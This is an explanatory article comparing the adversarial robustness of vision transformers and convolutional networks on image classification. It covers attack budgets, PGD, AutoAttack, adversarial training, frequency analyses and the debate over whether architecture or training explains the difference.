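# Adversarial robustness of vision transformers and Point Transformers compared with convolutional networks

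## What is being compared, and how an attack is measured

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the classifier assign it to the wrong class. Early research on these attacks focused on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard design for image recognition through the 2010s. The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, relies on an operation called self-attention, and researchers soon asked whether it was harder to fool than a CNN. Their answers conflict, partly because the networks they compared differ in size and training as well as design, and partly because the attacks differ. A network that withstands one attack may fail completely under a slightly stronger one.

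### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. Work on ImageNet, a benchmark of 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly uses colour images of 224×224 pixels. Each pixel has three values, so an image of this size contains 150,528 numbers. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score.

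A CNN computes the scores with filters, which are small grids of learned weights covering, for instance, 3×3 pixels. The network multiplies each value under a filter by the matching weight, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position in the image with the same weights. The result is a map of where a local pattern occurs, such as an edge at a certain angle. Later layers apply further filters to these maps. Each output of a layer depends only on a small neighbourhood (locality), and shifting the image shifts the map by the same amount (translation equivariance). Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* that both properties hold in every layer, whatever the training data. Because of locality, information from opposite corners of an image can be combined only after many layers.

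The same paper introduced the ViT, which drops most of this structure. It cuts the image into square patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a word. With patches of 16×16 pixels, a 224×224 image gives (224 × 224) / (16 × 16) = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, which a learned linear map turns into a vector, the patch's token. The network adds a learned vector for its position to each token and puts a "class token" at the front of the sequence. The tokens then pass through a stack of layers (12 in the Base model) that alternate self-attention with a small network applied to each token separately. The network computes the class scores from the final state of the class token.

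Self-attention is the step in which tokens exchange information. The formula comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, who designed the transformer for machine translation:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The layer multiplies each token by three learned matrices to obtain three vectors, called the *query*, *key* and *value*. The matrices Q, K and V stack these vectors for the whole sequence. To compute a token's output, the layer takes the dot product of the token's query with every key and divides each result by the square root of the key dimension, $d_k$. The softmax function turns these results into positive weights that sum to one, and the output is the weighted sum of all the values. Without the division, large dot products would push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish.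 A ViT runs several such operations, called "heads", in parallel in each layer and combines their outputs.

The important difference for an attacker is that a convolution's weights are fixed after training, while self-attention computes its weights from each image. Changing one patch can therefore alter both what that patch contributes and how heavily every other token draws on it, from the first layer onwards. It is hard to predict whether this makes attacks easier or harder, because a sum over 196 patches might dilute a disturbance or spread it to every token.

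In practice, ViTs and CNNs differ less than their designs suggest. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far attention reached in a trained ViT, some heads in the lowest layers drew on most of the image, while others stayed highly local, much like early convolutional layers. They also found that ViTs need more data. When pre-trained on ImageNet alone, their larger ViTs did worse than comparable ResNets (a family of CNNs that serves as the usual baseline), and they overtook the ResNets only when pre-trained on 14 to 300 million images. Many publicly available ViTs have therefore been trained on far more data than the CNNs they are compared with. Later papers often use DeiT, a ViT trained on ImageNet alone with heavy data augmentation, because it removes this difference.

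### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by an attacker to make a network answer wrongly. The standard way to look for one is to maximise the network's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. For classifiers this is normally the cross-entropy, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Given a clean image $x_0$ with correct label *y*, the attacker tries to solve

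$$\max_{x}\; L(x, y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The ℓ∞ norm of the change, $\lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty$, is the largest change to any single value. The attacker may alter all 150,528 values, but none by more than the budget ε. Other attacks are limited by the Euclidean length of the change, or are confined to a small region that may change by any amount, called an adversarial patch. Most comparisons of ViTs with CNNs use the ℓ∞ budget.

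The size of a budget depends on the scale of the pixel values. Ordinary digital images store each value as one of 256 levels, from 0 to 255, but most attack software rescales the values to run from 0 to 1. One grey level is then 1/255, or about 0.004, so a budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level and a budget of 4/255 is exactly four levels. Different scales are easy to confuse. A well-known demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used a budget of 0.007, which the paper described as the smallest step of an 8-bit image. That was correct for the scaling inside its network, but 0.007 is nearly two levels on a 0–1 scale.

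The two sides of the ViT debate have used different attack budgets. Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, ran their main direct attacks with budgets of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, treat 4/255 (about 0.016) as the standard case. A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of a grey level, so if the original pixels sit on whole grey levels, saving the attacked image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round the change away. A test at 0.001 is therefore better read as a measure of a network's sensitivity than as a model of a real attack.

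Such small changes can affect a model's output because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 input values, and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker with a budget of 0.001 lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.001 and raises each input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Every change then lowers the score, by a total of 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1.5. If the score is the log-odds between two classes, this drop reduces a 60% probability to about 25%. Random noise of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.004, nearly 400 times less, because its effects mostly cancel out.

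| Budget (0–1 scale) | In 8-bit grey levels | Worst-case shift of the linear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 1.5 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 4.5 |
| 0.005 | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 15 |
| 4/255 (0.016) | 4 | 24 |
| 8/255 (0.031) | 8 | 47 |

Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument, and went further by proposing that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave too much like linear functions. That stronger claim has not held up well. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a clean image and its attacked version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear along the attack direction than along a random one. The example therefore helps explain why high-dimensional inputs are dangerous, but it is only a rough guide to what happens inside a ViT or a CNN.

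### Projected gradient descent

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives a local estimate of the worst direction, which can't be read from the weights of a real network. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues, computes this gradient once and moves every input value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. One large step often misses the worst perturbation because the loss surface is curved.

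Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Each step applies

$$x_{t+1}=\text{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\big(x_t+\alpha\cdot\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_t,y))\big)$$

The attack starts from the clean image or from a random point within the budget around it. It runs the image through the network to get the loss, then works backwards through the network to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each input value. It keeps only the sign of each response, plus or minus, and moves the value by a fixed step α in that direction. Finally it clips: any value that has strayed further than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the allowed range, and any value outside the legal range for a pixel goes back inside it. Then the next step begins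 from the new image. (The word "descent" is a leftover from optimisation, where the convention is to minimise; the attack descends on the negative of the loss.)

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, against an attack that takes seven steps of two grey levels each and can change each pixel by at most eight levels in total. A pixel whose original value is 100 can therefore move anywhere between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the attack moves it to 105, 107 and then 109, which clipping reduces to 108. The pixel then stays at 108 unless the gradient changes sign.

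The number of steps in an attack makes a large difference to the measured accuracy. The network produced by this training classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. The same network's accuracy was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against twenty steps.

### AutoAttack and robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Some papers instead report the attack success rate, the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. The two measures have different denominators. If a network classifies 80 of 100 clean images correctly and an attack causes errors on 60 of those, its robust accuracy is 20% and the attack success rate is 75%. Sample size also matters when differences are small. Shao and colleagues computed robust accuracy on 1,000 images, so a figure near 50% has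 a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Bai and colleagues used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which lowers the standard error to about 0.2 points.

A failed attack does not prove that no successful one exists, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes that bound loose. Certified methods such as randomised smoothing guarantee a lower bound instead. PGD can be weak for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness. Its fixed step size may suit one network and not another. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that it is rounded to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow.

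AutoAttack is a response to these failures. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning by the user:

- *APGD-CE* is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. The step begins at twice the budget. At set checkpoints the attack halves it if progress has stalled, and resumes from the best point so far.
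- *Targeted APGD-DLR* uses the same procedure with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. In its basic form this divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so that multiplying all the scores by a constant changes nothing and extreme confidence no longer hides the gradient. The targeted version aims in turn at the nine wrong classes that score highest on the clean image.
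- *Targeted FAB* searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary into another class, rather than for the highest loss within a fixed budget.
- *Square Attack* uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 of them, and needs only the scores that the network returns.

AutoAttack counts an input as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein's results show why this matters. One CIFAR-10 defence kept a robust accuracy of 89.5% against APGD-CE but 0.0% against targeted APGD-DLR. Another lost no accuracy to FAB but fell to 20.4% under Square Attack, and to 18.5% when all four attacks were counted together. Across 49 published models without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the common standard,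 and the RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank networks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes the leaderboard as covering more than 120 defence models. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test and did not claim that it finds every adversarial input.

### Adversarial training

The networks above that kept a substantial robust accuracy did not get it from ordinary training. Most of them owe it to adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images generated as training goes along. Mądry and colleagues wrote the objective as a minimum over a maximum:

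$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss on each image for the current network weights θ. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on those perturbed images. In practice, the procedure runs a few steps of PGD against the current network for each batch of images, then updates the weights on the results. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies this procedure if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, in part because many CNNs use ReLU, an activation function whose slope jumps at zero. Mądry and colleagues still found that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily.

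Adversarial training has drawbacks that affect any comparison between architectures. Each PGD step requires an extra forward and backward pass through the network, so some researchers, including Bai and colleagues, train with a single step. Single-step training can fail when the perturbation budget is large. The CIFAR-10 networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM images became robust to FGSM but had no robustness to PGD. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training, compared with the 87.3% given above. The outcome also depends on network size. Small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes learned nothing useful and predicted one class for every image, while larger ones avoided this failure. A ViT and a CNN of unequal size could therefore differ in robustness for reasons unrelated to attention.

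### White-box and transfer attacks

Everything so far has assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target network's weights and can compute its gradients. Attackers of deployed systems often lack this access. A transfer attack instead computes the perturbation on one network, the source, and applies it to another, the target. This often works because networks with different designs and training data frequently misclassify the same attacked images. Square Attack does not need the weights either, but it has to query the target thousands of times, whereas a transfer attack can prepare the perturbation without querying the target.

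The result of a transfer attack depends heavily on the source network. Against seven-step PGD, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy when the attack used the network's own gradients. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy with the same adversarial training, and 86.0%, slightly below its accuracy on clean images, when they came from a copy with ordinary training. High robust accuracy under transfer may therefore reflect a poorly matched source more than a strong target. Transfer attacks can also check white-box results. If perturbations computed on another network do more damage than those computed on the target itself, the white-box attack has probably missed effective perturbations, and the target's apparent robustness is suspect.

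### Three positions on images

Shao and colleagues argue that ViTs withstand small perturbations better than CNNs, mainly because they rely less on fine, high-frequency patterns in the image. Bai and colleagues reply that earlier comparisons were unfair in model size and training, and that a CNN trained with suitable parts of the transformer's recipe is just as robust. In a review of later work, *In Transformer We Trust?*, Mondal and Jagtap (2026) argue that ViTs are as vulnerable as CNNs but fail in different ways. They report that ViTs are particularly vulnerable to changes in the phase of an image's frequency components (roughly, where its patterns lie rather than how strong they are), a weakness linked to self-attention.

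The same question about attention and convolution applies to point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. The networks are different from those used for images, and attacks move, add or remove points instead of changing pixel values.

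## The case that vision transformers resist attack better than convolutional networks

Three research groups attacked the first ViTs in 2021, and all three concluded that these ViTs were harder to fool than CNNs. For their ImageNet comparisons, the groups downloaded weights that other researchers had published, so their figures describe the networks people used at the time.

### Three comparisons of published networks

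Shao and colleagues tested ViTs of three sizes, several hybrids of attention and convolution, and CNNs ranging from the small MobileNet to the large VGG16. None was adversarially trained. They attacked the models with 40 steps of PGD and then AutoAttack, using 1,000 ImageNet test images. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 (on the 0–1 scale), ViT-S/16, a small ViT with 16×16 patches, kept a robust accuracy of 48.1%, compared with 13.2% for the CNN ResNet50-32x4d. Both networks classify 77.6% of clean images correctly, so clean accuracy does not explain the gap, which is also far larger than the sampling error. The ViTs also had higher certified accuracy and resisted transfer attacks better.

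ViT-S/16 has 49 million parameters against the ResNet's 25 million, and it was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, a collection of 14 million images. These advantages may explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. DeiT-S/16, with 22 million parameters and no training data beyond ImageNet, matches the ResNet's accuracy on clean images (77.7%) and kept 30.2% accuracy under the same attack. Extra data did not help the CNNs. A ResNet50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept only 8.1%. Shao and colleagues also checked whether PGD had run for too few steps against the ViTs. The loss on ViT-S/16 levelled off well below the loss on a ResNet18, so more steps would not have closed the gap.

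Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, compared ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 (the base and large sizes) with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on images from the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial-attack competition. They included versions of each with and without extra pre-training data. After twenty steps of PGD with a budget of 0.3/255, or about 0.0012, ViT-B/16 still classified 36.4% of the images correctly, compared with 31.7% for the same design trained on ImageNet alone and 13.7% for ResNet-50. When Benz and colleagues repeated the attack on the ImageNet validation set, the ViTs were more robust than the CNNs in over 945 of the 1,000 classes, so a few easy categories can't account for the result.

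They also ran the Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's output label and searches for the smallest change to the image that changes that label. On 100 images, the changes it found had a Euclidean length of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50. The attack uses no gradients, so uninformative gradients can't explain this result.

Benz and colleagues report an exception at their smallest budget, 0.1/255, where a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone misclassified 44.9% of the attacked images, compared with 35.8% for ResNet-50. The gap mostly reflects a difference in clean accuracy, because these figures include images that the networks had misclassified before any attack, which were 20.8% of the set for the ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet. If the attack corrected none of those errors, it caused the ViT to misclassify about 30% of the images it had originally classified correctly, compared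 with 31% for the ResNet.

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, avoided this problem by choosing 1,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly. They tested three ViTs, four hybrids and three CNNs with about a dozen attacks. Some limited the largest change to any pixel value, and others limited the number of changed pixels, the sum of the changes or their Euclidean length.

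They conclude that ViTs or hybrids are more robust than CNNs, but their results are less uniform. ViT-S/16 was the hardest network to fool with AutoAttack, averaged over budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. Under PGD at 1/255, though, the ResNets did about as well as ViT-L/16 and better than ViT-B/16. Under FGSM, the hybrids did best, and ResNet50 beat both of the smaller ViTs. A network with attention usually came first, but which one depended on the attack. Seven of the ten networks contained attention, so a random ranking would also put one of them first 70% of the time. The PGD attack was also fairly weak. It took ten steps, each one tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changed sign. This study adds breadth, but most of the support for the case comes from the other two.

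### The high-frequency explanation

Any image is a sum of wave patterns with different spatial frequencies. Low frequencies vary slowly across the image and carry overall shapes and shading, while high frequencies vary from one pixel to the next and carry sharp edges, fine texture and noise. Shao and colleagues propose that CNNs learn many faint high-frequency patterns that happen to correlate with the class labels but mean little to a person. A small perturbation can easily overwrite these patterns. If ViTs learn fewer of them, attackers lose the easiest way to fool the model.

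To test this idea, they split each perturbation into coarse and fine parts and measured the damage that each part did alone:

$$x_{\text{freq}}=\text{IDCT}\big(\text{DCT}(x_{\text{pgd}}-x_0)\odot M_f\big)+x_0$$

1. Run 40 steps of PGD against the network in the ordinary way, which gives the attacked image $x_{\text{pgd}}$.
2. Subtract the clean image $x_0$, so that only the perturbation remains.
3. Apply the discrete cosine transform (DCT). It converts the perturbation into a 224×224 grid of coefficients, each of which gives the strength of one wave pattern.
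4. Multiply the grid, entry by entry, by a mask $M_f$ of zeros and ones. The low-pass mask keeps a 32×32 block of the lowest frequencies, and the high-pass mask keeps a 192×192 block of the highest.
5. Apply the inverse transform (IDCT), add the result to the clean image and let the network classify it.

| Part of the perturbation kept | Network | Robust accuracy, budget 0.001 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.01 |
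|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| Low frequencies | ResNet50-32x4d | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| High frequencies | ViT-B/16 | 66.3% | 33.4% |
| High frequencies | ResNet50-32x4d | 47.7% | 3.3% |
| Everything | ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 0.9% |
| Everything | ResNet50-32x4d | 28.2% | 0.4% |

When the perturbation contains only low frequencies, both networks lose about 16 points of accuracy as the budget grows from 0.001 to 0.01. When it contains only high frequencies, the ViT loses 33 points and the ResNet loses 44, which leaves the ResNet's accuracy near zero. At the larger budget, the high-frequency part alone harms the ResNet nearly as much as the complete perturbation does. ViT-B/16 still classifies images correctly fairly often under either part alone but almost never under the complete perturbation, so a successful attack on it seems to need several frequency ranges at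 once.

The low-pass mask keeps about 2% of the coefficients, the high-pass mask keeps 73%, and neither keeps the remaining quarter. Because the masks differ so much in size, comparing the two networks under the same mask is more informative than comparing the two masks.

Benz and colleagues reached a similar result without an attack, by filtering clean images and measuring accuracy. Removing high frequencies hurt the CNNs more, while removing low frequencies hurt the ViTs most. A ResNet-50 with extra pre-training beat ViT-L/16 when the filter kept most frequencies but fell behind it when the filter kept only the lowest.

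Further support comes from an experiment that Aldahdooh and colleagues designed for another purpose. They attacked each network with PGD at 4/255, which fooled ResNet50 on 98.7% of images and ViT-B/16 on 99.5%. They then compressed the attacked images as JPEG files, which discards mostly fine detail. ResNet50's error rate dropped to 27.9%, whereas ViT-B/16's dropped only to 90.2%, so much of what had fooled ResNet50 was evidently in the detail that compression removes. VGG16, also a convolutional network, fits this pattern less well because its error rate was still 73.8% after compression. Compression is also not a reliable defence, since ResNet50's error rate on compressed images rose back to 85.4% when the attack took such processing into account.

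Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Aldahdooh and colleagues plotted the frequency content of sample perturbations and found that those for ResNet50 clustered at low frequencies, while those for ViTs spread across the whole range. They concluded that a wide spread is a sign of robustness, because the attacker has to alter more of the spectrum. But the plots show which frequencies are strong in a perturbation, and those are not necessarily the ones that do the damage. The compression result deserves more weight because it measures the damage directly.

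### Evidence from hybrid networks

If high-frequency features make a network fragile, a ViT should become easier to attack when it is given a stage that learns such features. Published hybrids allow a rough test. ViT-B/16-Res passes the image through a ResNet50 and feeds the resulting feature map to the transformer instead of raw patches. T2T-ViT repeatedly merges neighbouring tokens before the main transformer layers, which helps it pick up local structure such as edges and lines. The table gives Shao and colleagues' results for AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001.

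| Network | Training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16-Res | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 84.0% | 27.7% |
| DeiT-S/16 | ImageNet | 77.7% | 30.2% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | ImageNet | 80.1% | 12.9% |

In both pairs, the hybrid is more accurate on clean images but less robust. The filtered attack links this loss of robustness to high frequencies. At a budget of 0.01, the high-frequency part of the perturbation reduces accuracy to 7.3% for ViT-B/16-Res and 33.4% for the plain ViT-B/16. The low-frequency part reduces it to 79.0% and 55.8%, respectively. The convolutional stage appears to have made the network more vulnerable to fine patterns and less vulnerable to coarse ones. This is better evidence for the explanation than the original comparison of a ViT with a ResNet, because much of the network stays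 the same.

Shao and colleagues make two related claims on weaker evidence. They report that a larger share of transformer layers makes a hybrid more robust, since T2T-ViT-24 kept 20.8% where T2T-ViT-14 kept 12.9%. But T2T-ViT-24 also has wider layers and nearly three times as many parameters. They also suggest that CNNs with features borrowed from transformers close part of the gap, citing ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN with larger filters and a patch-based first layer. ConvNeXt kept 42.4% under PGD, well above the older CNNs, but only 15.9% under AutoAttack, no better than VGG16's 16.7%.

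Aldahdooh and colleagues found that hybrids were the most robust networks under several attacks, including FGSM and a form of PGD that limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Adding convolution may therefore reduce robustness to some attacks but not others.

### Shift invariance

Benz and colleagues offer another reason why convolution might make a network easier to attack. A CNN applies the same filters across the whole image, so it tends to recognise a pattern wherever it appears. This property, called shift invariance, is normally an advantage, but it may also give an attacker more places to insert a misleading pattern.

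They illustrated the idea with a data set of two images, each a grey square with one black stripe through the centre, vertical in one image and horizontal in the other. They trained a small CNN, a small ViT and a fully connected network, which shares no weights between positions, to tell the images apart. All three had between 4.5 and 5 million parameters. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools a network, needed a change with a Euclidean length of 12.6 for the CNN, 25.1 for the fully connected network and 27.8 for the ViT.

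The perturbations also differed by architecture. Against the fully connected network, the attack mainly added one faint stripe of the opposite orientation through the centre, the region that network had learned to use. Against the CNN, it added stripes across the whole image, because a stripe counted as evidence in any position. The ViT's perturbation was divided into squares that matched its patches.

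The experiment is easy to interpret but is weak evidence about real images, and Benz and colleagues themselves call the link vague. It is also better evidence about convolution than about attention, because the fully connected network, which has no attention, was almost as hard to fool as the ViT under this attack.

### Does low-frequency reliance cause robustness?

The filtered attack shows that published ViTs and CNNs differ in which frequencies hurt them, but this is a correlation across a handful of networks that also differ in size, data and training. The filter is also applied only after PGD has optimized the perturbation over all frequencies, so neither the low-frequency nor the high-frequency part was optimized to work alone. An attack restricted to low frequencies from the start might find a much more damaging low-frequency perturbation.

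*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2022) tests an attack that shifts the phase of an image's wave patterns and can confine its search to a chosen range of frequencies. Shifting only the highest frequencies worked better than shifting all of them against ResNet50, but it was the least effective option against ViT-B/16. The ViT therefore resists high-frequency changes even when the attack targets them. When the attack could use every frequency, however, the transformers were more vulnerable than the ResNets to phase changes at strengths where most attacks succeeded, although they were at least as robust to ordinary pixel changes. Much of the ViT advantage may therefore come from testing with pixel attacks such as PGD, which tend to act through high frequencies.

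More recent experiments confirm that the two designs fail at different frequencies. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked networks on three sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They removed high frequencies from both the clean and the attacked images and compared accuracy. When only low frequencies remained, CNNs did almost equally well on both, so the attack had done little damage there, but transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on the attacked images. This method shares the limitation described above, because the filtering again came after the attack. Without filtering, an attack with a budget of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks of both kinds to 0.0%.

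The best evidence on whether relying on lower frequencies makes a network robust concerns only CNNs. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026; a different group from the 2021 authors) studied CNNs trained to match activity in the human visual cortex, which makes them more robust, with ordinary CNNs as controls. Networks whose perturbations had more of their energy in a high-frequency band were less robust, with a rank correlation of −0.81. The researchers then trained CNNs to rely on low frequencies by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. This changed the networks' frequency reliance far more than matching brain activity had, but it improved robustness only modestly. At least in CNNs, frequency reliance seems to be more a correlate of robustness than a cause. A ViT's lower reliance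 on fine detail may likewise explain only part of its advantage.

### Each network under its own best training

Bai and colleagues trained their ViTs and CNNs in the same way to make the comparison fair. Shao and colleagues instead used each network as its designers had tuned it, arguing that a shared training setup can also be biased because it may suit some networks better than others. For example, a ViT trained with settings chosen for a ResNet might do badly because of those settings. Using the designers' settings also fits the practical question of which published network is easier to attack.

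The drawback is that training and architecture vary together, and training can matter a great deal. Shao and colleagues tested three versions of the same base-size ViT with AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001. The DeiT version, trained on ImageNet with heavy augmentation, had a robust accuracy of 20.4%. The version pre-trained on ImageNet-21K reached 39.8%. The third reached 59.8% after training on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. Training alone therefore changed robust accuracy by 39 points, more than the 35-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d.

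## The case that training, not architecture, explains the difference

Bai and colleagues object that the early comparisons changed several things at once. Their example is a comparison of a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters, with a ViT-B, which has about 86 million. The networks also differed in training data, number of epochs (passes through the training set) and augmentation (random alteration of training images). Any of these differences could produce a gap in robust accuracy that looks like an effect of self-attention.

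Part of the objection doesn't apply to some of the results. Model size and training data can't explain why Shao and colleagues' DeiT-S/16 beat a ResNet by 17 points, but other differences in training might.

### A matched pair

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for 100 epochs each, only on ImageNet. DeiT-S has 22 million parameters and classifies 76.8% of clean ImageNet images correctly. ResNet-50 has 25 million parameters and classifies 76.9% correctly.

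The two models were matched in size, data, training length and clean accuracy, but not in optimiser or augmentation. ResNet-50 used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the usual optimiser for CNNs, and no regularisation except weight decay. DeiT-S used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight, and three strong augmentations: RandAug distorts an image at random, MixUp blends two images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another. Without these augmentations, DeiT-S overfits and loses accuracy.

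Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001 on the 0–1 scale (about a quarter of a grey level), DeiT-S kept a robust accuracy of 22.1% and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. The gap is well beyond sampling error, but it is only about a quarter of the gap Shao and colleagues measured between networks of nearly the same sizes, although they used a different ResNet variant and weights trained by others. At 4/255 (four grey levels), an ordinary attack strength, both networks scored 0.0%, so the transformer's lead offers no protection there.

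### Adversarial training and the activation function

To compare the designs at 4/255, Bai and colleagues trained both networks adversarially, using a single step of PGD to generate the training images. DeiT-S could not be trained this way until they adjusted its augmentation. At first the transformer did better, as expected from the earlier studies. Then they changed one component of the ResNet, its activation function, which is the simple nonlinear function a network applies to its intermediate values.

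| Network, adversarially trained at 4/255 | Clean accuracy | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S with GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

Replacing ReLU, the standard activation function in CNNs, with GELU, the standard in transformers, raised the ResNet's robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 9.1 points. This left it 0.01 points ahead of DeiT-S, a difference of five images in 50,000. Such a close match is partly luck, but the nine-point gap had clearly closed. The improvement is slightly larger under AutoAttack than under PGD, so it is unlikely that GELU merely made the network's gradients harder for attacks to follow.

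### Why a smooth activation helps

ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. GELU multiplies the input *x* by Φ(*x*), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *x*, which gives a similar shape with a rounded corner.

Suppose an intermediate value is −0.1 on the clean image and the perturbation raises it to 0.1. ReLU has zero slope at −0.1, so the gradient carries no information about this value, even though the value will affect the output once the perturbation is in place. GELU has a slope of about 0.42 at −0.1 and 0.58 at 0.1, so the gradient on the clean image is fairly close to the gradient on the attacked image. An attack with many steps can correct such errors by recomputing the gradient, but the single-step attack used in this training can't, so the network trains on weaker attacks and learns less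 from them.

The idea comes from Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, who studied ResNet-50 with nearly the same training setup. (Xie is also an author of the paper by Bai and colleagues.) Better gradients could improve either the attacks or the weight updates, and Xie and colleagues measured the two effects separately. They kept ReLU itself in the network but substituted the slope of a smooth function when computing gradients. They then measured accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 4/255:

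| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Constructing the attacked images | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating the weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Better weight updates contributed more to the improvement than better attacks during training did. Robust accuracy rose further, to 38.7%, when the network used the smooth function itself and not only its slope. SiLU, the best smooth function tested, reached 42.3%.

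More computation did not substantially improve the ReLU network's robustness. Adding a second attack step to each round of training raised robust accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training for twice as long improved clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8 points, so a lack of training time alone does not explain the network's weaker robustness.

### What the tie rules out

The experiment shows that a network can match DeiT-S under this attack without self-attention. It also shows that ReLU was holding the ResNet back, and ReLU plays no part in moving information across the image. This is strong evidence that attention was not responsible for DeiT-S's lead over the ReLU version.

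Bai and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that architecture doesn't matter. They describe GELU as part of the transformer's training recipe, but it is an activation function, so it remains part of the network after training. Taken literally, their result is that one architectural choice made a nine-point difference. The finding separates the effect of attention from the effects of the other design choices introduced with it, so "training, not architecture" is a loose summary.

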